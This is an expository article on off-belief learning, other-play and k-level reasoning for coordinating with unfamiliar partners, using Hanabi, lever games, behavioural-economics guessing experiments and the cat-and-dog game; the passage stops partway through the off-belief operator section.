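# Off-belief learning and k-level reasoning for coordination with unfamiliar partners

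## Why agents trained together fail with new partners

Off-belief learning and k-level reasoning are ways of training agents to cooperate with partners they have never met. Both come from cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn a task by trial and error and share one reward. Usually the whole team trains together, and it tends to develop private signals that a newcomer cannot read. Off-belief learning and k-level reasoning instead start with an agent that draws no clever conclusions from its partner's moves, then add such conclusions one step at a time.

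Most of the experiments use the card game Hanabi. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test for artificial intelligence because players can succeed only by working out why their partners act as they do.

### The rules of Hanabi

Two to five people can play Hanabi, but most research concerns the two-player game. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, so a perfect game puts 25 cards on the table. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and sees the partner's hand but not their own.

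On each turn a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches (at least one must). This costs one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- Discard a card. The card goes face up on the discard pile, and the team gets a hint token back.
- Play a card. If it is the next card for its colour's stack, it stays there. If not, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives. A successful 5 also returns a hint token.

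The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the third life is gone, or when the deck has run out and each player has taken one last turn.

Papers differ on how to score a team that loses all its lives. The published rules give it zero, and Bard and colleagues follow them, but much other research counts the cards played before that. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, call these "strict" and "partial" scoring. A pair that plays 14 cards and then makes its third mistake scores 0 under strict scoring and 14 under partial scoring. The choice matters a great deal for strangers but little for practised teams, which seldom lose all three lives. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same rule.

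Bard and colleagues calculate that the rules allow a team at most 29 hints: the eight it starts with, four from completed stacks (the fifth ends the game) and no more than 17 from discards. That is too few to tell the players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play, even though one hint can apply to several cards. A good team therefore has to infer more from a hint than its literal content.

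### What a hint establishes and what it suggests

On the first move of a game, only 1s are playable. A player learns that one card in her hand, and only one, is green, and she sees no green cards in her partner's hand. The deck has ten green cards, three of them 1s, so based on the rules alone, her card has a 30% chance of being playable, and playing it would be a poor gamble.

If the two players had agreed beforehand to name a colour only when the card is playable, the same hint would mean that playing the card is certain to succeed.

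*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses a green card in this way to separate two kinds of information. The card's colour is grounded information because it holds whatever policy the partner follows, even if the partner picked the hint by rolling dice. The player who receives the hint also has grounded information that her other four cards are not green, along with anything she can deduce by counting the cards in view. Reading the hint to mean that the card is playable relies on a convention, a shared regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond what the rules guarantee. The philosopher David Lewis's account, as restated in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), adds that a convention sustains itself and is one of several possible solutions to a problem. The players could equally have agreed that a colour hint means "keep this card for later".

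People do not always need to agree on conventions aloud. Bard and colleagues observe that beginners start hinting at playable cards in their very first game, and that their partners play cards they have only partial information about because they assume the hint had a purpose. Conventions can also depend on other conventions. Once a certain hint means "play this", a player who doesn't play the hinted card may be telling her partner that something else is more urgent.

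### Histories, policies and beliefs

The formal model used in this work is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), a team task in which each agent sees only part of the state and all agents share one reward. In Hanabi, the state includes both hands, the order of the remaining deck, the stacks, the discard pile, the tokens and the lives.

Agent *i*'s action-observation history, written τᵢ, is everything it has seen and done so far. A policy π gives the probability of each action after each such history. Because the policy depends only on the history, it must give the same probabilities for two different deals if they produce the same history for the agent.

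An agent's belief is the probability that it gives to each possible hidden state, here mainly to each possible hand of its own. After a hint, Bayes' rule updates it:

P(hand | hint) ∝ π(hint | hand) × P(hand)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The last factor is what the player believed before the hint. The factor before it is the partner's policy: how likely the partner was to give this hint, had the hand been this one. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put this update at the centre of interpreting another agent's actions. It has an awkward consequence, because a player cannot compute a belief from her history alone. She has to assume something about how her partner chooses. For the green card in the example above, three assumptions give three beliefs:

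| Policy assumed for the partner | Belief that the green card is playable |
| --- | --- |
| Picks one of the five cards at random and names its colour | 30% |
| Names a colour only if the card is playable | 100% |
| Names a colour only to mean "not playable yet" | 0% |

All three players have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence. Hu and colleagues conclude more generally that the full state is enough to determine how well a given policy will do from there on, but a single agent's history is enough only if we also specify which policy produced the past actions. Off-belief learning is based on the choice of that past policy.

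### Self-play and cross-play

A team's self-play score is what its members score when they play with the partners they trained with. To get a cross-play score, researchers pair one member from each of two teams trained in separate runs. In the two-player game, they have each team supply the first player in turn and average the results. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) interpret a large gap between the two scores as a sign that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions formed in training.

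Zero-shot coordination is the task of designing a training method whose separately trained agents work together the first time they meet. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task. Several designers are allowed to agree on a learning algorithm but not on the policies it produces, and they get no records of the other agents' behaviour and no practice games. This is easier in one respect than coordinating with an arbitrary stranger, because the partner has also been trained to work with strangers.

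A toy game from the same paper shows why self-play fails with new partners. Two players each pull one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice, and they get a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. A team trained by self-play will settle on one of the nine, because those pay more and its members can learn to coordinate during training. Another team will also settle on one of the nine, but probably a different one. When players from different teams are paired, their expected reward is 1/9, or about 0.11. They would have got 0.9 if every team had chosen the tenth lever. Self-play doesn't favor that choice because it scores agents only with partners from the same training run.

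The same thing happened in Hanabi on a larger scale. At the end of 2019, Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) was the strongest learning method for the two-player game. Agents in training must sometimes move at random to discover better play, but their partners learn nothing from a random move. During training only, SAD therefore also shows each agent the move its partner would have made without the randomness. This makes agents easier to read for the teammates they train with.

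In 2020 Hu and colleagues trained twelve SAD agents, using four network designs with three random seeds each. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their own training partners but only 2.52 with each other. Leaving out the worst agent raised the average for mixed teams only to 3.02, so a single bad run does not explain the low score. The off-belief learning paper lists the same 2.52 and gives a team zero if it loses all its lives, which is probably how most of the mixed games ended. In one pairing, an agent named a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took this as an instruction to play its second card.

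Not all self-play fails this badly. The 2020 experimenters raised SAD's cross-play score to 17.65 just by adding a training task, in which agents predicted whether each card was playable or safe to discard. Bard and colleagues had earlier found that one of their algorithms, Rainbow, reached nearly the same strategy in every run, perhaps because its agents remembered so little of the game that few strategies were open to them. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, brought self-play and cross-play scores close together in Hanabi with a standard algorithm, by rewarding randomness in the agents' choices much more strongly than usual. Self-play itself puts no pressure on agents to close the gap, and the SAD figure is best taken as showing how large that gap can get.

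The problem also occurs without joint training. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game between two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2, in a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life. GPT 5.2 held two 1s: a playable red 1 and a useless duplicate of the yellow 1 already on the table, which an earlier hint had marked as a 1. Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1", which touched both cards, and expected its partner to play the newly marked one. GPT 5.2 instead played the card with the older hint. The models agreed on the hint's grounded content, that both cards were 1s, but each added its own rule for choosing between them.

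### Other-play and the conventions it leaves

Other-play, the remedy in the 2020 paper, trains each agent with a partner that sees a randomly relabelled version of the game. For instance, the five colours might be shuffled, so that a signal like "red means play" stops working. The designer has to supply the game's symmetries, which are the relabellings that leave its rules and rewards unchanged.

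This works perfectly in the lever game. The nine levers that pay 1 are interchangeable, so neither agent can count on its partner picking the same one, and both choose the lever that pays 0.9. In Hanabi, it removes conventions that treat one colour differently from another without a reason in the cards. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) gives the typical example, in which one team uses blue to signal "play" and another uses red.

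Other-play has no reason to remove a convention that works just as well when the colours are relabelled. One such convention is that a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card", which one of the 2020 agents trained with other-play used. Another run can just as well settle on "discard your first card". Agents from the two runs cannot play together, even though neither convention breaks a symmetry of the game.

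Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduced the problem to a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they do not, and after the first round each sees what the other did. Under random relabelling, they match in the first round half the time. After a match, they can guarantee another by both repeating their choice or both switching. Each rule averages 0.5 per game, and other-play rates them equally. But a "repeat" player paired with a "switch" player fails in the second round whenever they matched in the first, and the pair averages −0.5. Swapping the names of the levers does not help, because "repeat" means the same thing under the new names.

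The same paper proposes a fix in which every designer trains several policies and uses a shared scoring function to pick one. Treutlein and colleagues prove that this is optimal for the problem as the other-play paper framed it. They see this as a problem with the framing, because a shared but arbitrary scoring function is itself a convention agreed in advance, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to do without. They suggest that designers should be allowed to share only high-level ideas, but acknowledge that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

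Muglich and colleagues instead learn a wider class of relabellings from trained agents, so the designer doesn't have to supply them. This still works by widening the set of partners an agent must coordinate with, and it doesn't specify what an agent should believe when its partner names a colour. Off-belief learning determines that belief by fixing in advance the policy the agent assumes its partner followed in past moves.

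## How many steps ahead people reason about each other

An agent that adds inferences one step at a time has to stop at some point. If its partners are people, the right number of steps depends on how many steps people take. Behavioural economists have measured this since the 1990s, mostly with games that people play once and without talking. They compare people's choices with those of imaginary players who reason exactly one, two or three steps ahead.

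### Two models of limited reasoning

The level-k model, which machine learning researchers call k-level reasoning, starts from a level-0 player who ignores everyone else and usually picks at random. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best response, which is the option with the highest expected payoff under that assumption. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. Two papers from 1995 established this approach. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, applied it to a number-guessing game. Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players Models of Other Players*, tested five player types in games with three options per player. The types differ in what they believe about the other player and in how well they work out the best choice.

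The level-2 player in this model holds an odd belief, because she is certain that nobody at all picks at random. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let her expect a mixture instead. In their cognitive hierarchy, a level-k player knows the relative numbers of players at every level below her own. If f(h) is the share of the population at level h, she believes that the share is

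g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)] for h below k, and 0 for h equal to k or higher.

The share of people at each level k follows a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, so the model has only one number to estimate, the average number of steps τ. Camerer and colleagues chose this distribution because each further step puts more strain on working memory, so the ratio of level-k players to level-(k − 1) players should fall as k rises. In a Poisson distribution that ratio is τ/k. With τ = 1.5, about 22% of people are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% at level 4 or above.

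In both models, each player assumes that everyone else reasons fewer steps ahead than they do. Camerer and colleagues defend this assumption by citing evidence that people are overconfident about their relative skill. They also tested a version in which players take into account others at their own level, and it fit five datasets worse.

### Two thirds of the average

In Nagel's game, everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two thirds of the average. The standard game-theoretic solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by deviating alone. The only equilibrium here is for everyone to pick 0. Two thirds of the average can never exceed 66.7, so no one has a reason to guess higher than that. But if nobody guesses above 66.7, no one has a reason to guess above 44.4, and repeating the argument brings the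 limit down toward 0.

A level-k player takes only a few of these steps and starts instead from 50, the average of the random level-0 guesses. In a group large enough that one guess barely moves the average, a level-1 player picks two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player picks two thirds of 33.3, or 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8.

The cognitive hierarchy model predicts the same guess for level 1 but not for level 2. With τ = 1.5, there are 1.5 level-1 players for every level-0 player, so a level-2 player believes that 40% of the others guess at random and 60% guess 33.3. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and picks two thirds of that, 26.7. A level-3 player does the same calculation over levels 0, 1 and 2.

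| Level | Guess under level-k | Guess under the cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

The models' predictions differ more at higher levels. Level-k guesses shrink towards 0, but cognitive hierarchy guesses level off just above 22, because even a very deep thinker still expects some others to guess at random.

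### What people chose

Nagel ran the two-thirds version with 67 people in four sessions, for a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) per round. The first-round average was about 37. Nobody chose 0, and only 10% chose a number above 67. Nearly half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22, the level-1 and level-2 choices, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or deeper. The best guess, given what everyone else chose, would have been about 25, so someone who reasoned all the way to the equilibrium of 0 would have lost.

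Each group played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each one. The guesses fell quickly, and by the last round the median in every two-thirds session was 10 or lower. Most of the fall came from people starting their reasoning from a lower number, rather than from reasoning more steps ahead. When Nagel measured each guess from the previous round's average instead of from 50, two steps remained the most common depth throughout, though the share of people at three steps rose from 12% in the second round to 25% in the fourth.

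Guesses near 22 are weak evidence for level 2, since other ways of thinking lead to the same number. A player could rule out everything above 66.7 as foolish, assume that the others choose at random from what remains, and guess two thirds of their expected average of 33.3. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, designed an experiment to distinguish such rules. Their 88 subjects played 16 guessing games, each with different limits and targets for the two players, and got no feedback between games. Each game allowed a subject between 200 and 800 different answers, so repeatedly matching one rule's exact prediction by luck was very unlikely. Forty-three subjects matched a single rule exactly in at least seven games: 20 matched level 1, 12 level 2, three level 3 and eight the equilibrium. No subject met this standard for the rule of eliminating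 foolish choices first. These are the clearest individual data in favour of level-k, but a third of the subjects fitted no rule reliably, even after a fuller statistical analysis that also used records of what they looked up.

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, asked whether people stop reasoning early only because the guessing game is awkward. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The obvious starting point is 20, so a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18 and a level-3 player for 17, without any multiplication. A second version, called the cycle version, also gives the bonus to a player who asks for 20 when the other asks for 11. The equilibrium is the same in both versions.

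| Request | Equilibrium | Basic version (108 students) | Cycle version (72 students) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5% | 6% | 13% |
| 19 (level 1) | 10% | 12% | 47% |
| 18 (level 2) | 15% | 30% | 22% |
| 17 (level 3) | 20% | 32% | 10% |
| 16 | 25% | 6% | 4% |
| 11 to 15 | 25% | 14% | 3% |

Even in a game this simple, people rarely went beyond three steps. When the students wrote down their reasons afterwards, only one described a chain of four steps. Those who asked for less than 17 often said they had guessed. In a third version, every request below 20 cost the same and 70% still chose 17, 18 or 19, so the cost of going lower does not seem to have stopped them.

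Arad and Rubinstein suspect that the limit on how many steps people reason about each other also appears in language. They cite psychologists who found that most people cannot follow a sentence in which two people's thoughts about each other are nested four deep. But they point out that a level-3 player doesn't have to hold such a sentence in mind, because she can work out what level 0 does, then level 1, then level 2, and remember only the latest answer.

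### Does a level belong to the person or to the situation?

The two versions of the money game suggest that how many steps ahead people reason depends partly on the game's rules. Students from the same classes received one version or the other at random, and adding one rule moved the most popular choice from level 3 to level 1. Arad and Rubinstein think the rule made 20 look more attractive, so that students expected more of the others to pick it and chose 19 to undercut them.

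Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012), in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, changed what players believed about their opponents but kept the game the same. Undergraduates played the two-thirds game in groups of eight. The 91 students who faced other undergraduates guessed 35.1 on average. Another 99 were told that their opponents were seven economics graduate students with training in such games, and they guessed 28.6 on average. One in ten of these students guessed roughly 0, while none of those facing other undergraduates did.

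A third group of 85 students faced seven computers that picked numbers at random. Anyone who can reason at least one step should guess about 32 against them (slightly below 33.3, because a player's own guess counts towards the average). The group's mean barely changed, at 34.3, but the share of guesses close to the level-1 answer rose from 25% to 49%, and the standard deviation dropped from 21 to 14. So some students who could have reasoned further did not, because that would have been a mistake against random opponents.

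Agranov and colleagues then had 54 students submit eight guesses at once, for groups ranging from all computers to all graduate students. The average guess fell as graduate students replaced computers, although a little over half of the students seemed to guess at random regardless of the group. Potamites and Schotter (2007), in *Endogenous Cognitive Types*, found that some kinds of public advice also shifted the distribution of levels in the same game.

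There is also evidence that people differ from one another in stable ways. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's 43 subjects kept to one rule across many games, although the games were all of one family. Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 groups that had played guessing games. Their estimates were 3.7 for game theorists and 3.0 for students at the California Institute of Technology, but only 1.1 for Nagel's participants and 1.0 for a group of chief executives. These figures reflect expectations as well as ability, because game theorists playing each other have good reason to expect deep reasoning from the other players. Higher stakes may also raise τ. It was about twice as high in a game with $4 at stake as in the same game with $1, though only 14 people played for the higher amount.

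Georganas, Healy and Weber had people play against opponents who had done well or badly on a quiz of strategic intelligence. According to Agranov and colleagues, some players adjusted to the stronger opponents, but neither their own quiz scores nor their levels predicted who would. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2014) model how many steps a player reasons as a trade-off between the effort of another step and its possible gain. They treat the player's beliefs about the opponent's limits separately.

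This evidence suggests that a person's level describes how they played a particular game against particular opponents. Someone who played at a low level may have been able to reason further, and levels measured among students playing each other may not apply to people who think their partner is an expert or a machine.

The graduate-student result also exposes a gap in both models. They assume that a level-2 player believes nobody is above level 1, so they don't specify what she does once she learns otherwise. Agranov and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that each undergraduate places the graduates one level above themselves. An undergraduate who would normally guess 22 then expects the graduates to guess about 14 and picks 9.5. This assumption fits the direction of the change, but it isn't part of either model.

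### How much depends on level 0

Levels are counted from level 0, so the level assigned to a choice depends on where level 0 is assumed to start. If level 0 in the guessing game picked 100 instead of 50, the next guesses would be 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6, and someone who guessed 30 would count as level 3 instead of level 1. Nagel could rule this out because she also ran sessions with a target of four thirds of the average. In that game, a player who starts reasoning from 100 stays at 100, but the guesses clustered around 67 and 89, one and two steps up from 50.

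Other games offer no such check. Arad and Rubinstein describe a dispute over a hide-and-seek game, in which one player hides something and the other guesses where. Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri assumed a particular level 0, and their best-fitting model put many players at levels 3 and 4. Stefan Penczynski studied the arguments players gave in the same game and found that they did not share a starting point and that few took more than two steps from their own.

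Camerer and colleagues call random choice at level 0 a "placeholder assumption". It also helps with the statistics by giving every choice some probability, so one unexpected choice can't rule out the whole model. In three of the games from Stahl and Wilson, many people chose the equilibrium option although no number of reasoning steps from random play leads to it. The model fit these games best with τ set to zero, which treats everyone as a random player. Camerer and colleagues left these games out when they estimated a single τ for that data set. They suggest that letting some level-0 players choose the equilibrium would fix the model, but a level 0 that changes to suit each game explains much less.

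The money game is the best answer to this worry. Asking for 19 is the best response both to any opponent whose most likely request is 20 and to one who picks completely at random, which leaves little room for dispute about where the chain of reasoning starts. Even in this game, choices are an imperfect guide to reasoning. In *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, Lindner and Sutter confirmed that people take few steps and that repetition hardly changes this. Under time pressure, though, play moved closer to equilibrium, where low requests are common. If low requests were taken as a sign of more reasoning steps, this would mean that people think more deeply when rushed. Lindner and Sutter instead suggest that hurried players go by intuition and feel less drawn to the high numbers.

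A two-player version of the guessing game challenges what both models assume about players above level 0. Two thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one, so 0 beats any higher guess and players don't need to predict what the other will do. The cognitive hierarchy model therefore predicts that everyone at level 1 or above will choose 0, which is 78% of people if τ is 1.5. Camerer and colleagues found that more people chose 0 with two players than with three, but far fewer than 78% did. Among 24 students at a community college, the average guess was 54. These players failed to see which guess would win, rather than failing to think about the other person, and both models assume that only level 0 makes this mistake.

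### Prediction in new games

A model with an adjustable number should also predict games that weren't used to set it. Camerer and colleagues estimated τ from four of five sets of experiments and predicted the fifth, repeating this for each set. The model's squared errors were smaller than those of the Nash equilibrium in all five. For three sets of games with two to four options per player, they were between about half and a sixth as large. In a game where twelve people decide whether to enter a market of limited size, the two theories did almost equally well because people come close to equilibrium there without practice.

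They also calculated how much players would have gained by best responding to each theory's predictions. Using the cognitive hierarchy model would have captured between 17% and 71% of the possible improvement over participants' actual earnings, compared with −4% to 39% for Nash equilibrium. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of this research, likewise finds that level-k and cognitive hierarchy models often predict behavior better than equilibrium when people play a game for the first time.

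Nash equilibrium is fairly easy to beat, however. Quantal response equilibrium is harder to beat. In that model, players understand each other correctly but make mistakes, and they make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) showed that the cognitive hierarchy is a special case of a wider model that combines noisy choices with players who underestimate the others. Its experiments found noisy choices that responded to payoffs and, in some of the games, players who underestimated others. Some of what looks like shallow reasoning may therefore be error, but error alone would not produce the clusters of guesses in Nagel's data or the long runs of exact matches that Costa-Gomes and Crawford recorded.

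### Games in which everyone wants the same thing

In most of these experiments, players compete or are rewarded for outguessing one another, whereas players in Hanabi share one score. The models also apply to games with a shared score, and they make a good prediction for one of them.

In a stag hunt, each player chooses between a joint project and a safe option. If everyone joins the project, each player gets 1; otherwise, those who joined get nothing. The safe option always gives a fixed amount, say 0.4. With two players, a level-1 player expects her partner to choose at random, so joining is worth 0.5 on average and she joins. With three players, the chance that both others join is only a quarter, so she plays safe. Higher-level players make the same choices. At τ = 1.5, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts that 89% of people join in pairs and 89% play safe in groups of three. Camerer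 and colleagues point out that larger groups do end up with the worse outcome more often.

The same reasoning can be poor advice for a team. If the safe option yields 0.6, a level-1 player refuses to join the joint project even with only one partner. Every higher-level player also refuses, because in this model, once one level reaches an equilibrium, all higher levels stay there. Yet both players would be better off with the joint project.

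K-level reasoning also fails in the lever game from the previous section, where nine levers give a reward of 1 and a tenth gives 0.9. A level-1 player assumes that her partner chooses at random, so she expects 0.1 from any of the nine and 0.09 from the tenth, and picks one of the nine at random. A level-2 player expects this and does the same. Two players at level 1 or above therefore do as badly as partners from separate self-play teams, because neither considers which choice would be best if both reasoned in the same way.

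Hu and colleagues raise a further objection for games with many moves. A level-1 player assumes that her partner has acted at random and will keep doing so. In Hanabi, the assumption about past moves is useful because it leads her to take a hint to mean only what the rules guarantee. But assuming random moves in the future ruins her own play. Giving a hint uses up a token, and she has no reason to give one to a partner who won't act on it. A level-2 player can do better because she assumes a partner who does act on information, but progress may be slow. Even in a turn-based game with nothing hidden, a cognitive hierarchy generally needs as many levels as there are moves to reach the best policy. Cui, Hu and colleagues nevertheless trained such hierarchies with neural networks in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022).

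An average of 1.5 steps may also not apply to games like Hanabi, where players must work out hidden facts from each other's moves. Camerer and colleagues mention unpublished data in which the average, τ, was below 1 for signalling games, where one player has to infer what the other knows from the other's action. They suggest that updating beliefs about another player takes up memory that people would otherwise use for further steps.

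### The same recursion for language

Communication offers a better starting point than random behaviour, because words already have meanings. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman's Rational Speech Acts model, published in 2012, builds a hierarchy on them. At the bottom is a literal listener, who believes what a word establishes and nothing more. A speaker then chooses words with this listener in mind, and a more sophisticated listener interprets the words with that speaker in mind. For a word u and an intended meaning m, the three steps are:

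- Literal listener: L₀(m | u) ∝ P(m) if u is true of m, and 0 otherwise.
- Speaker: S₁(u | m) ∝ L₀(m | u)^α, where a larger α means a stricter preference for the clearest word.
- Pragmatic listener: L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) × P(m).

The last line is the same update a Hanabi player makes after a hint, using the partner's policy from the line above.

Suppose a red 1, a red 2 and a blue 1 lie face up, and the speaker wants the listener to pick one of these cards. She may say only "red", "blue", "one" or "two". Each card is equally likely to be the target, and α is 1.

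A literal listener who hears "red" gives each red card a 50% chance. A speaker who means the red 1 has two equally vague words, "red" and "one", and says each half the time. A speaker who means the red 2 can say "two", which identifies the card with certainty. Because "two" is twice as likely as "red" to lead the literal listener to the right card, she says "two" with probability 2/3 and "red" with probability 1/3. A pragmatic listener who hears "red" compares the 1/2 chance that a speaker would say it for the red 1 with the 1/3 chance for the red 2, and concludes that the red 1 is 60% likely. A second round of this reasoning raises the figure to about 64%. If speakers always chose the clearest word, one round would make the red 1 certain.

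"Red" has come to suggest the red 1 without prior agreement. Two strangers could each infer this alone, using only the literal meanings, the set of cards and the assumption that the speaker wants to be understood. The 1s and 2s in a guessing game have no such shared starting point.

Hu and colleagues note that this model explains much of how people communicate, but that researchers have mostly applied it to simple tasks in which one person speaks and the other listens. They present off-belief learning as a way to train a similar hierarchy for longer games, where a move can be both an action and a message.

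## Computing a policy that uses only grounded information

An agent trained by off-belief learning interprets its partner's past moves as if a fixed base policy π0, usually random play, had chosen them. When it plans ahead, it assumes that everyone will follow π1, the new policy it is learning. Other methods use one policy for both purposes:

| Method | Partner's past moves come from | Partner's future moves come from |
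| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | π1 | π1 |
| Best response to a random partner (level 1) | π0 | π0 |
| Off-belief learning | π0 | π1 |

The assumption that the partner's past moves came from π0 is false, since the partner has followed π1 from the first move. Hu and colleagues accept the false assumption because it fixes what a hint means before training starts. With a random π0, a hint carries only grounded information, so training partners cannot give it a private meaning.

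The assumption about the future gives players a reason to hint, which a level-1 player lacks. If a player tells her partner on the first turn of a Hanabi game that one of his cards is a 1, she can expect him to play it, so the hint is worth a token.

### The cat-and-dog game

Hu and colleagues test the idea on a game with only two moves. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and a wall hides it from Bob. In the version that *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* spells out, Alice does one of four things:

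- Bail out. The team gets 1 and the game ends.
- Remove the wall so that Bob can see the pet. This costs the team 5.
- Turn on a lamp on Bob's side, which is free.
- Leave the lamp off, which is also free.

If Alice has not bailed out, Bob either bails out for 0.5 or guesses the pet. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10.

A team that trains together can use the lamp as a code. If "on" means cat and "off" means dog, the team earns 10 in every game. The opposite code works just as well, and Forkel and colleagues point out that relabelling the game turns one into the other. A self-play run is therefore equally likely to settle on either code. Two players from different runs share a code half the time and earn 10. Otherwise, Bob names the wrong pet and they lose 10. The average across runs is about 0, less than Alice could have earned by bailing out.

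Off-belief learning solves the game backwards, starting with Bob's move. If the wall is still standing, Bob sees only the lamp. He assumes that Alice moved at random, so whether the lamp is on or off tells him nothing about the pet. A guess has an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0, so he bails out for 0.5. If the wall is gone, he names the pet he sees and earns 10.

Alice can now work out what each option is worth with this Bob. Bailing out gives 1, either use of the lamp gives 0.5, and removing the wall gives 10 − 5 = 5, so she removes the wall. A Bob from another training run makes the same calculation, so mixed teams also earn 5. Self-play teams earn 10 with their own members but average 0 when mixed with each other.

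Alice learns the same policy even if she starts training with a code. Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022) explains this with a similar game, in which Bob must guess whether a card is red or blue. Alice can either send him a "1" or a "2" for free or pay $1 to show him the card, and the players win $5 if he guesses right. She may begin by sending 1 for blue and 2 for red, but Bob treats the numbers as random, so he is right only half the time. Sending a number therefore earns $2.50 on average, while showing the card earns $4 after the $1 payment, so she gives up the code and shows the card.

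Agents do not always find the safe policy on their own, even when they are told that their partner is a stranger. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* gave the cat-and-dog game to language models with instructions to score well with independently developed partners. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat. In one game GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural reading of "on" was dog, and did not consider bailing out. Mixed pairs averaged well below 5. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe policy by removing the wall as Alice and bailing out as Bob when they saw only the lamp. Model size and reasoning effort predicted success poorly, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

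Some models that wrote a policy as program code relied on alphabetical order, but they disagreed about how to apply it. In English, "cat" comes before "dog" and "off" before "on", but in German the order of the animals is reversed (*Hund*, *Katze*). When the experimenters then added a short instruction to the prompt to avoid any signal that an equivalent signal could replace, the models consistently removed the wall. The instruction rules out the same codes as off-belief learning, but it relies on the model to recognise them.

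### The off-belief operator

The general method needs a name for what the players cannot see. Let H be everything that has happened in the game so far, including the hidden cards, and let τᵢ be player i's own action-observation history. The player's belief about H is

B₀(H | τᵢ) = P(H | τᵢ, all players followed π0).

The value of an action a is an average over this belief:

Q(a | τᵢ) = Σ_H B₀(H | τᵢ) × R₁(H, a).

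R₁(H, a) is the total future reward the team can expect if player i does a after H and everyone then follows π1. Averaging Q over the actions that π1 might choose gives the counterfactual value, which Hu and colleagues write as V^{π0→π1}(τᵢ). This is the future reward the team could expect if everyone had followed π0 until now and then switched to π1. It is counterfactual because nobody actually followed π0.

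The new policy chooses actions by a softmax rule, which gives better actions a higher probability:

π1(a | τᵢ) = exp(Q(a | τᵢ) / T) / Σ_b exp(Q(b | τᵢ) / T).

The temperature T sets how strongly the policy favours the best action. At a very high temperature, all actions are about equally likely. As T approaches 0, the policy picks the best action almost every time, or chooses evenly among the best actions if several are exactly tied.

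In the cat-and-dog game with T = 1, when Bob sees only the lamp, he bails out 45% of the time and guesses each animal 27% of the time, because the values of these three actions (0.5, 0 and 0) are close together. Alice's options differ more in value, so she removes the wall 97% of the time, and the team averages 4.85. With T = 0.1, Bob bails out 99% of the time and the average is 5.00 to two decimal places.

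The off-belief operator is the procedure that takes π0 and returns π1. It assumes that players move one at a time, so games with simultaneous moves need extra care.

### Why a random base policy drops out

Hu and colleagues define a grounded belief as one that uses the player's observations but draws no conclusion from the partner's choice of action. It gives each history the probability

B_G(H | τᵢ) ∝ P(chance events in H) if H fits everything player i has observed, and 0 otherwise.

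In Hanabi, the chance events are the shuffle and the deal. A hint still rules out hands that don't fit it. For example, a "green" hint that points at the second card rules out any hand whose second card is red. This belief leaves out why the partner chose that hint over another.

A belief based on π0 has more factors. For every history that fits the observations, Bayes' rule gives

B₀(H | τᵢ) ∝ P(chance events in H) × π0(a₁ | …) × π0(a₂ | …) × …,

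with one factor for each move so far. The player's own moves never affect the result, because she knows what she had seen when she made them. Her partner's moves usually do. Different hidden hands would have shown the partner different things, and he might have chosen differently.

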